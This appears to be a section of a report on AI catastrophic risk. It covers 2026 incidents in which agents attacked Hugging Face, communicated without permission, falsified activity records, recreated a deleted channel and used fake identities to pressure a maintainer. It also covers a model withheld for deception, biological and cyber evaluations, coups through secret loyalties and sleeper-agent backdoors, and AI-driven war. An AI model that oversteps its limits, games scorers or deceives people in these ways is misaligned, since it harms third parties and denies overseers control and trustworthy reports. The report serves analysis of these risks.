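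Kulveit and colleagues distinguish two outcomes. In the milder one, people stay comfortable, perhaps through welfare payments or shares in AI companies, but have little say in what happens. In the worse one, AI businesses outbid people for land and energy until many can't afford necessities, and humanity could eventually die out. They count permanent disempowerment as an existential catastrophe because humanity would lose the ability to choose its own future. Whether a comfortable but powerless future is that bad is partly a value judgement, as with the permanent dictatorship discussed earlier.

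One reason for doubt is that societies already support many people whose labour they don't need. Pensioners in most rich democracies have incomes and considerable political influence. But they live among workers who expect to retire one day, and the government still needs those workers. Nobody knows whether political rights would last if almost nobody's labour were needed.

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that gradual scenarios include only the feedback that makes matters worse. People in them move towards catastrophe without much opposition, which is not how societies have usually responded to new technology. People also act on what they expect. A rumour that a bank is failing can make it fail, because customers rush to withdraw their money. Similarly, fear of advanced AI could set off strikes, bans or political conflict before the technology arrives.

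Local opposition has already stopped some American data centres, which supports Jedlička's point. But opposition works best while people still have something to withhold. A strike does little to an employer who has already replaced the strikers. Resistance in one country might also shift the work to another. Jedlička thinks the most serious disruption could come from how people react to the prospect of advanced AI, as well as from the technology itself, and he doesn't predict that resistance would make the transition peaceful.

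### What AI agents did in 2026

Gradual disempowerment would probably take years to show up in wages and government budgets. We have more direct evidence on whether AI agents stay within the limits people set. In July 2026, OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of agents that it meant to keep isolated from one another. Some of the agents attacked Hugging Face, whose website developers use to share AI models and data.

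METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that roughly 1,200 agents had communicated without permission, sending more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them took part in the attack. Many had received tasks that were impossible because of a mistake in the test and were looking for a way to pass anyway. They had already worked out how to produce correct answers but expected the scoring system to check how they got them. Most of the attack seems to have been an attempt to learn more about that system. As far as METR could tell, OpenAI had never included the check they expected.

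The agents cooperated more than the investigators had expected. One handed out hundreds of assignments, and some risked failing their own tasks to get information for the group. They joined the attack even though they acknowledged in their written reasoning that it went beyond what they had been asked to do. At least one refused because it had concluded that the activity was malicious, according to a passage from the report discussed on the forum LessWrong.

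Agents also falsified parts of their own activity records. METR found this in about 7% of the records it examined, always as small tests that were easy to spot. Greenblatt (2026), one of the investigators, writes that the agents were mainly trying to fool the automated scorer and rarely seemed motivated to deceive people. But a technique that fools a scorer could also mislead a human investigator.

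METR's account has important limits. Three investigators spent six days at OpenAI and relied on AI agents to read most of the material, because there was far too much for them to read. Those agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models involved in the attack, and METR couldn't rule out that it had misled the investigators. The investigation also didn't cover how the behaviour arose in training, whether it was part of a wider pattern, or whether the agents in the attack would have done something worse in other circumstances.

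Later that month a similar problem occurred at the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models. AISI's *Incident Report* covers 122 runs of a hacking challenge with seven models. In 10 of those runs, AISI counted 19 unsanctioned actions against real people or organisations. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them in nine of its 43 runs, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in one of its 35 runs. In the most serious case, an agent tried to add malicious code to a public software project and used fake identities to press the person in charge to approve it, but he refused.

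AISI had given the agents internet access and turned off the developers' filters against hacking to measure their full abilities. In some runs, faulty instructions also led the agent to believe it couldn't succeed without going beyond the task. But agents sometimes behaved this way even when they had what they needed to solve the challenge properly. The 19 actions weren't independent, because most came from one agent's sustained effort and later agents reused accounts and material that an earlier one had left.

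### Intent, ability and damage

Experts disagree about what these incidents reveal. In Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again*, Melanie Mitchell of the Santa Fe Institute treats them as reward hacking, a problem much older than today's agents. "You ask an AI system to hack, and it hacks," she says. She thinks talk of AI "going rogue" obscures the decisions people made, and she worries more about people who deliberately give agents dangerous tools. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the safety organisation Apollo Research, finds it more worrying that models from several companies took routes their operators hadn't authorised. He argues that the companies still haven't fixed this, even though they stand to gain billions by doing so.

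Both accounts describe agents that pursued assigned tasks by unauthorised means. Nothing in these incidents shows an agent seeking power for its own sake or planning a permanent escape, but the four-step argument doesn't require a desire for power. It predicts that agents will seek access and get around restrictions when this helps with some other goal, as these agents did. OpenAI's researchers also reported that after the company deleted the channel its agents had used to communicate, the agents created another one and carried on. This comes closest to resisting correction, although the agents may have treated the deletion like any other obstacle.

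AISI couldn't establish when its agents knew they were acting in the real world, or how far they believed they were in a fictional test. An agent that believes it is in an exercise might behave better when it knows that real people are involved. But relying on that would be unsafe, since the attempts to deceive someone were real either way.

In November, OpenAI disclosed that an agent had written programs to secretly copy outgoing email to an unauthorised recipient, though it never ran them. The company suspected, but wasn't sure, that this was an unintended result of training meant to protect the agent against malicious instructions.

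The agents that attacked Hugging Face were able to break into a real company and coordinate hundreds of participants over several days. IBTimes UK's *Rogue AI Agents Spark Cyber Fears* reports that they ran code on dozens of the company's servers, gained full control of one and exposed a limited amount of private data. The computer scientist Stuart Russell told an audience in November that agents had also taken over a large part of OpenAI's own computing systems, which he considered a significant loss of control. METR's investigation didn't cover that part of the incident.

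People regained control each time, but not always quickly. The attack on Hugging Face began on 11 July, and OpenAI noticed unusual activity on the 19th. AISI stopped all its runs within an hour of its security alert, but by then the behaviour had been going on for about three days. Ciaran Martin, who founded the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, thinks the main failure in these incidents was that nobody was monitoring the agents. Monitoring helped in September, when an OpenAI agent got around a restriction on internet access during training. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* reports that an alert came within 15 minutes and the company stopped the run about two and a half hours later.

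The damage so far has been far below anything this report calls a catastrophe, and AISI found no real-world harm from its incident. Forecasts of much worse damage depend on how fast the agents' abilities grow. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, warned in September that within 6 to 12 months a similar swarm could take over the internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Cotra, one of METR's investigators, feels that the July incident was more than halfway from the cheating of six months earlier to a full AI takeover. This is her personal impression, and there is no agreed scale for measuring it. Keeping control of a company while its staff try to get it back is also a very different task from breaking into a website.

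Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks, has long rejected the idea that intelligent machines would try to dominate people. He argues that the drive to dominate comes from human evolution, not from intelligence, and that engineers can build machines with safe objectives. He also doubts that today's language models can lead to human-level intelligence. The 2026 incidents don't refute these views, but they make them less reassuring. The agents had no drive to dominate and didn't match people at most other tasks, yet they took over computers in pursuit of a test score. LeCun's confidence in engineering may still prove justified, since developers have only recently started to train agents for such long and open-ended work.

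### The model OpenAI didn't release

The idea that competition will push companies to deploy unsafe systems was partly tested in September, when OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to release in October. Rai (2026), in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*, reports that in internal tests the model was more deceptive than its predecessor. It sometimes described its actions inaccurately, and it tended to go beyond its authorised task without checking first.

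According to Mint, the model had also become less likely to give up on difficult work, and OpenAI faced a trade-off between making it persistent and keeping it within limits. If the same training makes agents both more useful and harder to control, companies will have a commercial reason to tolerate some disobedience.

Tests of the earlier GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI did release, raised similar concerns. In AISI's simulations, it carried out an unsanctioned attack through other people's software in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol and none for GPT-5.5, according to Eastern Eye's *OpenAI scraps GPT-6.1 Astra release after safety tests raise concerns*. It sometimes did so after AISI had told it which targets were off limits. Every target was simulated, OpenAI's usual safeguards were off, and the model may have recognised the simulation, so the figures don't measure how often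 this would happen in ordinary use.

OpenAI's decision shows that a leading company will sometimes give up a planned release because of safety tests, even when it has strong rivals. But Engadget's *OpenAI reportedly cancels GPT-6.1 Astra's release over deceptive behavior* reports that the company planned to keep the same underlying model for later versions and train it to behave better. By November, OpenAI had released GPT-6.2 Astra.

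Withholding a model from release also doesn't prevent it from causing harm during testing. The main model in the Hugging Face attack was an unreleased OpenAI prototype that reached another company's servers during OpenAI's internal tests.

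## AI used for mass killing, seizures of power and war

An AI system that reliably does what people ask could still help them cause a catastrophe. Terrorists could use it to make weapons, a president could use it to escape the limits on his office, and governments could use it against one another. Solving the problem of controlling AI could even make a coup easier, because someone who wants to seize power needs AI that follows orders.

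### Intent and ability

Very few people want to kill millions of strangers, very few could make a weapon that would do it, and hardly anyone belongs to both groups. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo had money, laboratories and trained scientists, but the anthrax it sprayed over part of Tokyo in 1993 was a harmless vaccine strain, and nobody died. The FBI concluded that the anthrax letters that killed five Americans in 2001 came from a government scientist who had spent much of his career working on the disease.

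Suppose, using invented figures, that 10,000 people could make a pathogen able to start a pandemic, and that one person in a million would release it. The expected number of people with both the skill and the wish is then 0.01. If AI gave ten million people the skill, the expected number would be 10, even if nobody became more malicious. The real increase might be larger, because laboratories vet their staff and years of training probably deter people who mainly want to do harm.

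Pathogens cause more concern than most other weapons because they spread by themselves. An attacker needs roughly twice as much nerve agent to kill twice as many people, but a contagious disease can spread widely from a few first victims.

Someone who knows in theory how to make a pathogen may still be unable to make one, because laboratory work depends heavily on *tacit knowledge*. People pick up this knowledge by practice and find it hard to put into words, such as what healthy cells look like or how to keep a sample free of contamination. On AISI's biology questions, the best models far outscored biologists with PhDs, who averaged 38%. AISI cautions that a model needs far more than knowledge to match the help a PhD researcher gives in a laboratory, but models have also become much better at writing protocols and explaining why experiments fail.

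### A trial with 153 novices

In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) tested how much AI helps beginners in a real laboratory. They recruited 153 people with very little laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates, and randomly split them into two groups. Both groups could use the internet, but only one could also use the leading language models of mid-2025, without the usual safety filters. For eight weeks, the participants worked alone on five tasks that together resemble building a virus from its genetic sequence. The virus was a harmless type that researchers use in gene therapy.

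The main measure was how many people completed the three central tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus. Four of the 77 people with AI succeeded (5.2%), as did five of the 76 without it (6.6%). The ratio of the two rates is 0.79, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62. If the true rate without AI is 6.6%, that interval corresponds to a rate with AI of about 1.6% to 17%.

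The trial therefore doesn't show that AI made no difference. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of 18.8% without AI and 40.4% with it. They later calculated that, because so few people succeeded, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

AI seems to have helped more with the earlier steps. In the AI group, 69% of people grew cells to the required standard, compared with 55% of the others, and they did so about six days sooner on average. The AI group also had a higher completion rate on 21 of the 22 steps that the researchers tracked. When Hong and colleagues combined all five tasks, they estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% range from 0.74 to 2.62. They chose this analysis after seeing how few people had finished, so it is weaker evidence than the comparison they had planned.

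The models often gave wrong DNA sequences and recommended the wrong materials, and beginners couldn't easily spot these errors. Both groups rated YouTube as their most helpful resource, probably because videos show steps that are hard to describe. People who used AI more were not noticeably more successful.

A real attacker would face obstacles that the trial removed. Participants had a fully equipped laboratory and materials, and they never had to combine the tasks into a single project. But an attacker could take longer than eight weeks and use newer models. Five beginners also completed the central tasks with only the internet for help, which is a little alarming. The trial is good evidence that high test scores exaggerated how much AI helped beginners in 2025, but it can't show how much the models of late 2026 would help beginners or trained biologists.

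### Anthropic's thresholds

Developers also test their own models before release. Anthropic distinguishes between "CB-1" capabilities, which concern known chemical and biological weapons, and "CB-2" capabilities, which concern new ones. CB-1 capabilities would mainly let more people do what experts can already do, while CB-2 capabilities could let experts make something worse than any existing weapon.

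In June 2026, Anthropic published *System Card* (2026), a report on tests of Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which share an underlying model. According to the summary reproduced in *Claude Fable 5*, Anthropic treated the model as having CB-1 capabilities and judged that it fell short of CB-2. It said this judgement was much less clear than for earlier models, and thought that Mythos 5 without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers. Anthropic reached the same two conclusions about Claude Opus 5 in July.

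The November judgement also placed Mythos 5.2 below CB-2. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, Zvi quotes results from teams that used the model for 16 hours on difficult scientific problems. In a scenario about viruses that infect bacteria, 13 of 16 participants said they couldn't have finished in that time without it. Graders estimated that the work would have taken 15 working days without the model, up from 8.4 days for Opus 5.5. But no team's report has ever scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility, and the model tended to overrate how original its ideas were. Zvi agrees with the decision but asks what score would have changed it.

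This is a serious weakness, because a threshold is of little use if nobody can say in advance what would count as crossing it. The definition has also changed. ConductAtlas' *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification* reports that the earlier wording covered help for moderately resourced teams with expert support. The newer wording requires a model to be able to stand in for world-leading specialists throughout the development of a new weapon. Anthropic calls this a clarification, but the new threshold seems higher.

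Much also depends on how people judge the models' advice. *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1* finds that the decision rested mostly on exercises in which the model failed to show good strategic judgement or expert-level ideas. Such exercises are slow and expensive to repeat for every new model. *Do AI biorisk thresholds need intermediate warning levels* proposes that companies agree beforehand on milder warning levels that partial evidence could trigger. Anthropic has already done something similar by introducing protections against new weapons for Mythos 5, even though it concluded that the model hadn't reached CB-2.

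Evidence of actual attempts is sparse and ambiguous. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report September 2026* (2026) covers misuse that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, almost all of it with models less capable than Fable or Mythos. Fox Business' *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to use AI for biological weapons* describes five cases in which researchers used Claude for advanced biology that might also help someone make a weapon. Anthropic banned the accounts, but the cases don't establish that anyone was planning an attack, because the same experiments can serve medicine.

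### Simulated attacks on computer networks

The gap between knowledge and skill is much smaller in hacking, because an AI agent can type every command itself. Anthropic studied 832 accounts it had banned for cyber misuse by March 2026, and concluded that high-risk attackers now differ from low-risk ones in how well they organise AI agents to carry out an attack, rather than in technical skill.

AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that Mythos Preview was the first model to complete the evaluation's main test, a simulated 32-step attack on a company network that would take a human expert about 20 hours. It succeeded in three of ten attempts. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that a newer version of the model completed the same test in six of ten attempts. The newer version was also the first model to complete a second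 simulation, which centres on industrial equipment, succeeding in three of ten attempts.

AISI also measures the length of the hacking tasks that models can complete with 80% reliability. In November 2025 it estimated that this length was doubling every eight months, and by February 2026 it had shortened that estimate to 4.7 months. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then exceeded both trends, although AISI had only six tasks of eight hours or more to test them on.

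The simulated networks had no human defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms. The models also started with access to the network, which a real attacker has to obtain. AISI concludes that Mythos Preview could attack small, poorly defended companies, but it can't say whether the model would succeed against well-defended ones. Anthropic decided that even Mythos 5.2 was below the company's higher cyber threshold, which a model reaches if it can run whole operations by itself, develop new methods of attack and adapt to stay inside a network.

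It would also be hard to kill as many people with a cyberattack as with a pandemic. An attack could kill people indirectly by cutting off power, water or hospital systems for long enough, but engineers can often restore those services or run the equipment by hand. Hacking might contribute more to mass death by helping an attacker steal something like dangerous research or a powerful AI model.

### Whether attackers or defenders gain more

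The same models can help defenders find and fix weaknesses before attackers exploit them. In Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026), Mozilla's Brian Grinstead says that his team has used successive Claude models to strengthen the Firefox browser, and that each round has left fewer and subtler bugs. We would expect this if software has a limited number of serious flaws. Once Mozilla fixes a flaw and users install the update, attackers can no longer use it against them.

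But defenders need to find nearly all the flaws, while an attacker may need only one. Anthropic tested Mythos 5.2 on 1,829 known vulnerabilities, and it rediscovered 89.6% of them. If a program had ten such flaws and the model found each independently with that probability, it would find all ten only about a third of the time. An attacker with the same model would probably miss many of the same flaws, which helps the defender, but an attacker with a better model might find them. Mozilla found flaws roughly twice as fast with Mythos 5.2 as with Mythos 5.1, so each generation of AI may be able to find flaws that the previous one missed.

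Defenders can stay ahead if they get the best models first. Anthropic gives verified organisations access to Mythos and sells the public Fable, which blocks most high-risk hacking and biology requests. This lead is temporary, because other developers publish *open-weight* models, which anyone can download and run without supervision. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* found that the best open-weight models performed about as well as leading closed models from four to seven months earlier. The gap had been six to ten months through most of 2025.

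If that gap held, an open model would match Mythos Preview by about November 2026, seven months after Anthropic announced it. AISI warns that it can't predict from its results whether open models will repeat such a large jump. The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago* reports that by the time of that comparison, the closed models GPT-5.6 Sol and Mythos 5 could nearly complete the 32-step simulation. Open models also cost less to run. AISI estimated that one long run of the simulation cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, though DeepSeek's model got less far.

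In a few months, Mozilla can repair a browser, but a hospital cannot replace medical equipment that no longer receives updates. Well-run organisations will therefore probably become safer, while neglected ones become easier to attack. In the longer term, defenders could gain the advantage, especially if AI writes new software with far fewer flaws and installs repairs automatically.

The outlook for biology is worse, because no update can protect people from a new disease, and vaccines take time to manufacture and distribute. Some defences work without anyone identifying the pathogen, including stockpiles of good masks and systems that clean indoor air. Companies that make DNA to order can also screen orders, which makes an attack harder whichever AI model the attacker uses. Developers can publish a new open model in an afternoon, but these defences need years of investment.

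### Why a coup needs people

In March 1920, rebel troops occupied Berlin, the German government fled and Wolfgang Kapp declared himself chancellor. But civil servants refused to carry out his orders and workers went on a general strike. Kapp couldn't run the country, and he gave up after four days. When hardliners tried to take over the Soviet Union in August 1991, elite troops wouldn't storm the parliament building in Moscow, and that coup also collapsed within days.

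Plots that need many people are also hard to hide. If each member has a 5% chance of backing out and warning someone, a plot of 100 people has about a 0.6% chance of staying secret, compared with about 60% for a plot of ten.

Governments have also needed their people as workers and taxpayers, and Kulveit and colleagues fear that governments could ignore their citizens once AI did that work. 80,000 Hours' *Tom Davidson on how AI-enabled coups could allow a tiny group* links the rise of democracy to industry's need for educated citizens. The link is imperfect, since the Soviet Union industrialised under a dictatorship, but even Soviet leaders relied on millions of soldiers, engineers and officials, some of whom eventually refused to cooperate.

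People could lose this influence without anyone planning it, but somebody could also take advantage of the loss. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025) argue in *AI-enabled coups* that advanced AI could let a handful of people, or even one person, seize power in an established democracy.

### Routes to power

One way people who already lead a government or an army could seize more power is by replacing staff with AI systems that obey them personally. A human officer can ask whether an order is legal and may refuse to fire on a crowd, but an AI system will refuse only if its developers have trained it to. A head of state who controls how the army buys and configures its AI could insist on obedience, and could present this as a sensible precaution against military robots disobeying their commanders.

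Someone at an AI company could also give a model a *secret loyalty*, training it to serve him while appearing to serve customers. If armies and ministries then used that model, he would have agents inside all of them. He might need to corrupt only one generation of AI, if that generation helped build the next. *Sleeper Agents* (Hubinger and colleagues, 2024) gives some reason to take this seriously. It describes models trained to write safe code when told the year was 2023 and to insert flaws when told it was 2024. Standard safety training didn't reliably remove this behavior. These were deliberately simple examples, and a loyalty that had to guide a long conspiracy would be much harder to build and probably harder to hide.

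A small group could also gain power through exclusive access to AI that surpasses people at hacking, persuasion, strategy or weapons design. This would be like having thousands of brilliant advisers when opponents have none. An intelligence explosion would make this more likely, because it could turn a few months' lead into a huge difference in ability. A mild form of exclusive access already exists. Zvi points out that METR's recent estimate of the research speedup at Anthropic was for an internal model more advanced than Mythos 5.2.

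Any of these advantages could lead to a military coup carried out by AI-controlled forces instead of soldiers. A company could also build its own robot army if an industrial explosion made that possible. An elected leader might seize power without force by using AI to find legal loopholes, watch opponents and gradually weaken courts and elections. Leaders have taken power this way without AI, so AI would add to an existing danger.

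All of this faces considerable obstacles. Today's robots couldn't occupy a city, and AI can't yet replace most officials. Armies usually buy equipment slowly and test it for years. Several companies build leading models, so a faction using AI might face opponents with equally capable AI. Foreign governments would have a strong interest in stopping a group that looked likely to gain overwhelming power. Even a small team within a company would find it difficult to give a model a secret loyalty unnoticed if colleagues could inspect the training data.

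The conspirators would also have to trust their AI. A reader commenting on *AI-enabled coups* argues that anyone who used AI to seize power would make it very easy for the AI to keep that power, because few people would be left who could restrain it. This risk might deter careful plotters, but it might not stop reckless ones from going ahead and causing a loss of control.

Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar recommend that companies train AI to refuse to help with coups, check it for secret loyalties, and give several institutions access to their most powerful models. They also want governments to buy AI for critical systems from more than one supplier. Some of this advice conflicts with the best defence against terrorism, which is to keep dangerous abilities away from the public, because that leaves them in fewer hands. Publishing a model instead would stop any faction from monopolising it but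 would also make it available to terrorists. Sharing access among courts, legislatures and independent auditors is a compromise, but it only works if those institutions know how to use the models.

### Why AI could lead to war

International competition over AI could be dangerous even if every government prefers peace. In *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), the political scientist James Fearon explains how an expected shift in power can cause a war that leaves both sides worse off.

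Suppose two countries dispute something worth 100 to each of them. Country A would have a 50% chance of winning a war today, and fighting would cost it 20, so war now is worth 50 − 20 = 30 to A. Country B is about to develop much better military AI, after which A's chance of winning will fall to 20%. A expects that it would then have to accept a settlement worth only about 20, so it is better off fighting now. Both countries would prefer to divide the prize equally and avoid the cost of war, but B can't prove that it will honour the agreement once it is stronger.

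A only needs to *believe* that B is about to pull ahead. Governments may find it hard to judge how close a rival is to doing so, because companies keep their best models private and even specialists disagree about how fast AI is improving. During an intelligence explosion, a rival that looked six months ahead might seem impossible to catch, and a government might think it had only weeks to act.

A conflict over AI could start with sabotage. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) argues that major powers would disable a rival's AI project if it seemed close to giving that rival lasting dominance. They could start with cyberattacks and, if those failed, attack data centres. Hendrycks and colleagues think that fear of sabotage could discourage any country from racing ahead, much as fear of retaliation discourages a nuclear attack. But a dangerous advance in AI might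 be much harder to recognise than a missile launch, because it could happen on computers that also do ordinary work. Governments could easily disagree about whether a country was close to lasting dominance.

Military AI could also make a crisis escalate faster. On 6 May 2010, automated trading helped push American share prices down by about 9%, though most of the loss reversed within the hour. Exchanges can halt trading when prices fall too fast, but opposing armies have no shared way to pause a battle. If each side's drones respond within seconds to what the other's appear to be doing, a mistake could kill many people before a commander understands what has happened.

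### Nuclear deterrence

In Fearon's example, A attacks because its losses from war would be only 20. If they would be 1,000, attacking would make no sense, whatever happened to the balance of power. Nuclear weapons deter attack in this way as long as each side knows that the other could retaliate. AI could weaken deterrence by helping one side find the submarines and mobile missiles that its rival relies on to survive a first strike.

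An attacker would have to destroy all of a country's nuclear-armed submarines, because a single survivor could destroy several cities. If the country has ten at sea and the attacker has a 90% chance of destroying each, it would destroy all ten only about 35% of the time. With a 99% chance for each, that rises to about 90%. Deterrence could therefore remain strong through years of progress in detection and then weaken quickly. But the ocean is large and mostly opaque to sensors, and the defending country could also use AI to make its submarines quieter or to design decoys.

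Fear alone could do harm, because a government that thought its missiles were vulnerable might disperse them in a crisis, give more officers the authority to fire, or plan to launch as soon as it detected an attack. In September 1983, a Soviet warning system reported five incoming American missiles. The officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, guessed correctly that it was a false alarm, partly because he expected a real attack to involve many more. AI might have filtered out the error, or it might have given him more confidence in the warning.

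*How Might Artificial Intelligence Affect the Risk of Nuclear War?* (Geist and Lohn, 2018), a RAND Corporation report, describes how AI could undermine stability by making retaliation look less certain, even if it never found the missiles needed to retaliate. Better AI could also give leaders more accurate information and fewer reasons to panic. The experts Geist and Lohn consulted disagreed about which effect would be stronger.

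*AI Arms and Influence* (2026), by Kenneth Payne of King's College London, tested how AI models behave in a nuclear crisis. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of rival nuclear powers. At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in about 95% of the games, and no model chose to give in or withdraw. This is a good reason not to let such models make decisions about war. It is weaker evidence about the chance of a nuclear war, because the models were playing a game in which nobody could die, and governments have shown little wish to hand over the final decision. In November 2024, the American and Chinese presidents agreed that people should keep control over the use of nuclear weapons. But leaders who keep the final decision may still depend on AI to understand what is happening, especially if they have only minutes to decide.

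None of this shows that AI makes war more likely overall. Garfinkel warned in 2018 that the risks of shifting power, accidental escalation and misjudgement had been studied so little that nobody should assume AI would be destabilising. Research since then has described the mechanisms in more detail but still relies mostly on theory, simulations and expert opinion. AI might also make peace easier to keep by helping countries verify arms agreements, notice false alarms and defend themselves more cheaply.

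Garfinkel added that even a war caused by AI might not change humanity's long-term future, since the world has recovered from many medium-sized wars. Such a war would still be terrible for the people living through it, but someone worried mainly about permanent harm should worry most about a war between nuclear powers, or one that leaves the winner in control of everyone else.

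## Which risks are most serious

Two people can agree on every fact about an AI-assisted pandemic and an AI-assisted dictatorship and still disagree about which is more serious, because one may mean the more likely danger and the other the one that would do more harm.

### Five ways to compare dangers

The obvious criteria are the two that make up scale: *severity*, which is how much harm an event does, and *probability*, which is the chance that it happens within a stated period. The period matters, because a 10% chance by 2030 is a far more alarming claim than a 10% chance by 2100. Three other criteria can change the order:

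- *Permanence* is how far people would be unable to recover. It is really part of severity, but it deserves separate attention because a permanent harm also affects everyone born later.
- *Time left to act* is how long people have before their efforts stop helping. This can run out well before the harm arrives. AI might not make a military coup possible for ten years, but if armies choose their AI systems in the next three, the best chance to prevent the coup comes early.
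- *Spread* is how much of the world the harm reaches. If a disaster is confined to one country, others can send doctors and food, but nobody can send help from outside if every country is in trouble.

A harm can be less serious when it is spread widely than when it is concentrated in one place. About a million people die worldwide every six days, so a million extra deaths spread evenly across the world over a year would cause great grief but little disorder. The same number of deaths in a single country of five million people could destroy that country.

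### A likely disaster and an unlikely extinction

Suppose one danger has a 20% chance of killing a million people, and another has a 1% chance of killing all eight billion. The last column shows the second danger again with a 0.01% chance, in case 1% is too high.

| | 20% chance of a million deaths | 1% chance of eight billion deaths | 0.01% chance of eight billion deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected deaths | 200,000 | 80 million | 800,000 |
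| Deaths if it happens | 1 million | 8 billion | 8 billion |

The smaller disaster is 20 times as likely as extinction, but extinction ranks higher on both expected deaths (400 times as many) and worst-case deaths (8,000 times as many).

If the chance of extinction is 0.01%, the smaller disaster is 2,000 times as likely, and extinction accounts for only four times as many expected deaths. Expected deaths are equal when the chance of extinction is 0.0025%, or 1 in 40,000. Ranking these dangers by expected deaths therefore requires knowing whether the chance of extinction is nearer 1 in 10,000 or 1 in 100,000, and it is hard to imagine what evidence could settle that.

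Ranking risks by their worst case avoids relying on uncertain probabilities, but it would put extinction first even if its chance were one in a trillion, so we couldn't use it to decide which far-fetched dangers to ignore.

Expected deaths also don't reflect that extinction is permanent. Someone who counts the loss of future generations would rank extinction as the most serious risk even if its probability were far below 1 in 40,000, but someone who thinks that people who never exist lose nothing would still use the figures in the table.

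### What 272 experts thought

In late 2025, researchers from the University of Queensland and MIT FutureTech asked 272 experts to compare 24 risks from AI. They used the *Delphi method*, in which experts answer anonymously, read one another's reasons and can then revise their answers. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, June 2026) presents the results.

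The experts came from universities, companies, governments and civil society in 37 countries. To take part, they needed at least two years in a relevant job or three substantial research contributions. They rated only the risks they knew about, so between 34 and 163 people rated each one. There were three rounds, in September, October and November, and 214 people completed all of them.

For each risk, the experts divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, to show how bad they expected it to be by September 2030. They did this once for a "business as usual" scenario, in which governments and organisations add no new measures against AI risks, and again for a "pragmatic mitigations" scenario, in which they make sensible, cost-effective efforts. "Catastrophic" meant, for example, more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or civilisation-scale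 harm to something like democracy.

These are the five risks with the highest average severity under business as usual:

| Risk | Average severity (1 to 5) | Chance of catastrophe, business as usual (95% interval) | Chance of catastrophe with mitigation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 3.49 | 21.5% (16.9 to 26.4) | 12% |
| Competitive dynamics | 3.49 | 16.6% (12.0 to 21.6) | 7% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 3.49 | 21.0% (15.1 to 27.5) | 12% |
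| Power centralisation | 3.47 | 18.0% (12.1 to 24.8) | 11% |
| False information | 3.44 | 12.8% (8.9 to 18.1) | between 5% and 10% |

The order within the top five means very little, since only 0.05 points separate the first from the last. The categories also overlap. An AI system that helps someone make a biological weapon could belong under both "dangerous capabilities" and "weapons and cyberattacks". "Competitive dynamics" covers races between companies or countries, which are more a cause of other disasters than a separate kind of disaster.

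Ranking by average severity also favours risks that are very likely to do moderate harm. The experts gave AI misalignment, where systems pursue goals people didn't intend, about a 17% chance of catastrophe. That is higher than the figure for false information, yet false information made the top five and misalignment didn't.

Under business as usual, 18 of the 24 risks had at least a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe. Mitigation lowered the expected severity of every risk, but the chance of catastrophe stayed at 5% or more for all 24. It stayed above 10% for five: dangerous capabilities (12%), weapons and cyberattacks (12%), environmental harm (12%), inequality and unemployment (11%), and power centralisation (11%). One expert thought power centralisation would be especially hard to reduce because the companies that build AI are often the best placed to benefit from it.

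These figures can't be combined as if the risks were independent. On that assumption, 18 risks that each had a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe would give an 85% chance of at least one catastrophe. But one engineered pandemic could count under several headings, and if people handle one danger badly, they will probably handle others badly too. Saeri and colleagues warn that they didn't ask for the combined probability.

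The researchers also asked all the experts to pick the three risks that concerned them most, including risks outside their specialty. Weapons and cyberattacks came first, but only 26.8% of the experts chose it. Random picks would have given each risk 12.5%. Overreliance on AI came eighth in this vote but only twentieth by severity. The experts may worry more about dangers they see around them, or care about harms that the severity scale doesn't capture well.

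### How much weight the percentages can bear

MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, a web page that presents the results, points out that most established risk management frameworks would treat a 10% chance of catastrophe over five years as "intolerable". But the 10% is an average of what people believe, so it supports the argument less strongly than a measured rate would, such as the failure rate of an aircraft part.

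An average can also hide deep disagreement. If one expert in five put the chance of a catastrophe at 80% and the rest put it at 3%, the average would be about 18%, a figure none of them believes. Saeri and colleagues report that the experts disagreed sharply about how likely the catastrophic outcomes were, especially for risks with no historical record, such as misalignment and power centralisation.

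The panel may also have been more worried than AI experts in general. Some members nominated themselves, and only 20% of the 826 people with trackable invitations completed the survey. Each person rated risks in their own field, where people tend to see the most danger. The experts were specialists in AI risk without a record of accurate forecasting, and 79% of them came from Europe or North America. But they answered before AI agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, so they might give higher figures now.

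The mitigation figures are even weaker evidence. The survey didn't specify any measures, so one expert may have imagined a few company policies while another imagined strict laws. The experts also weren't asked which measures would work, which matters because effort can do more good when spent on a smaller risk that people know how to reduce than on a larger one that they don't.

### A million deaths or 100 billion dollars

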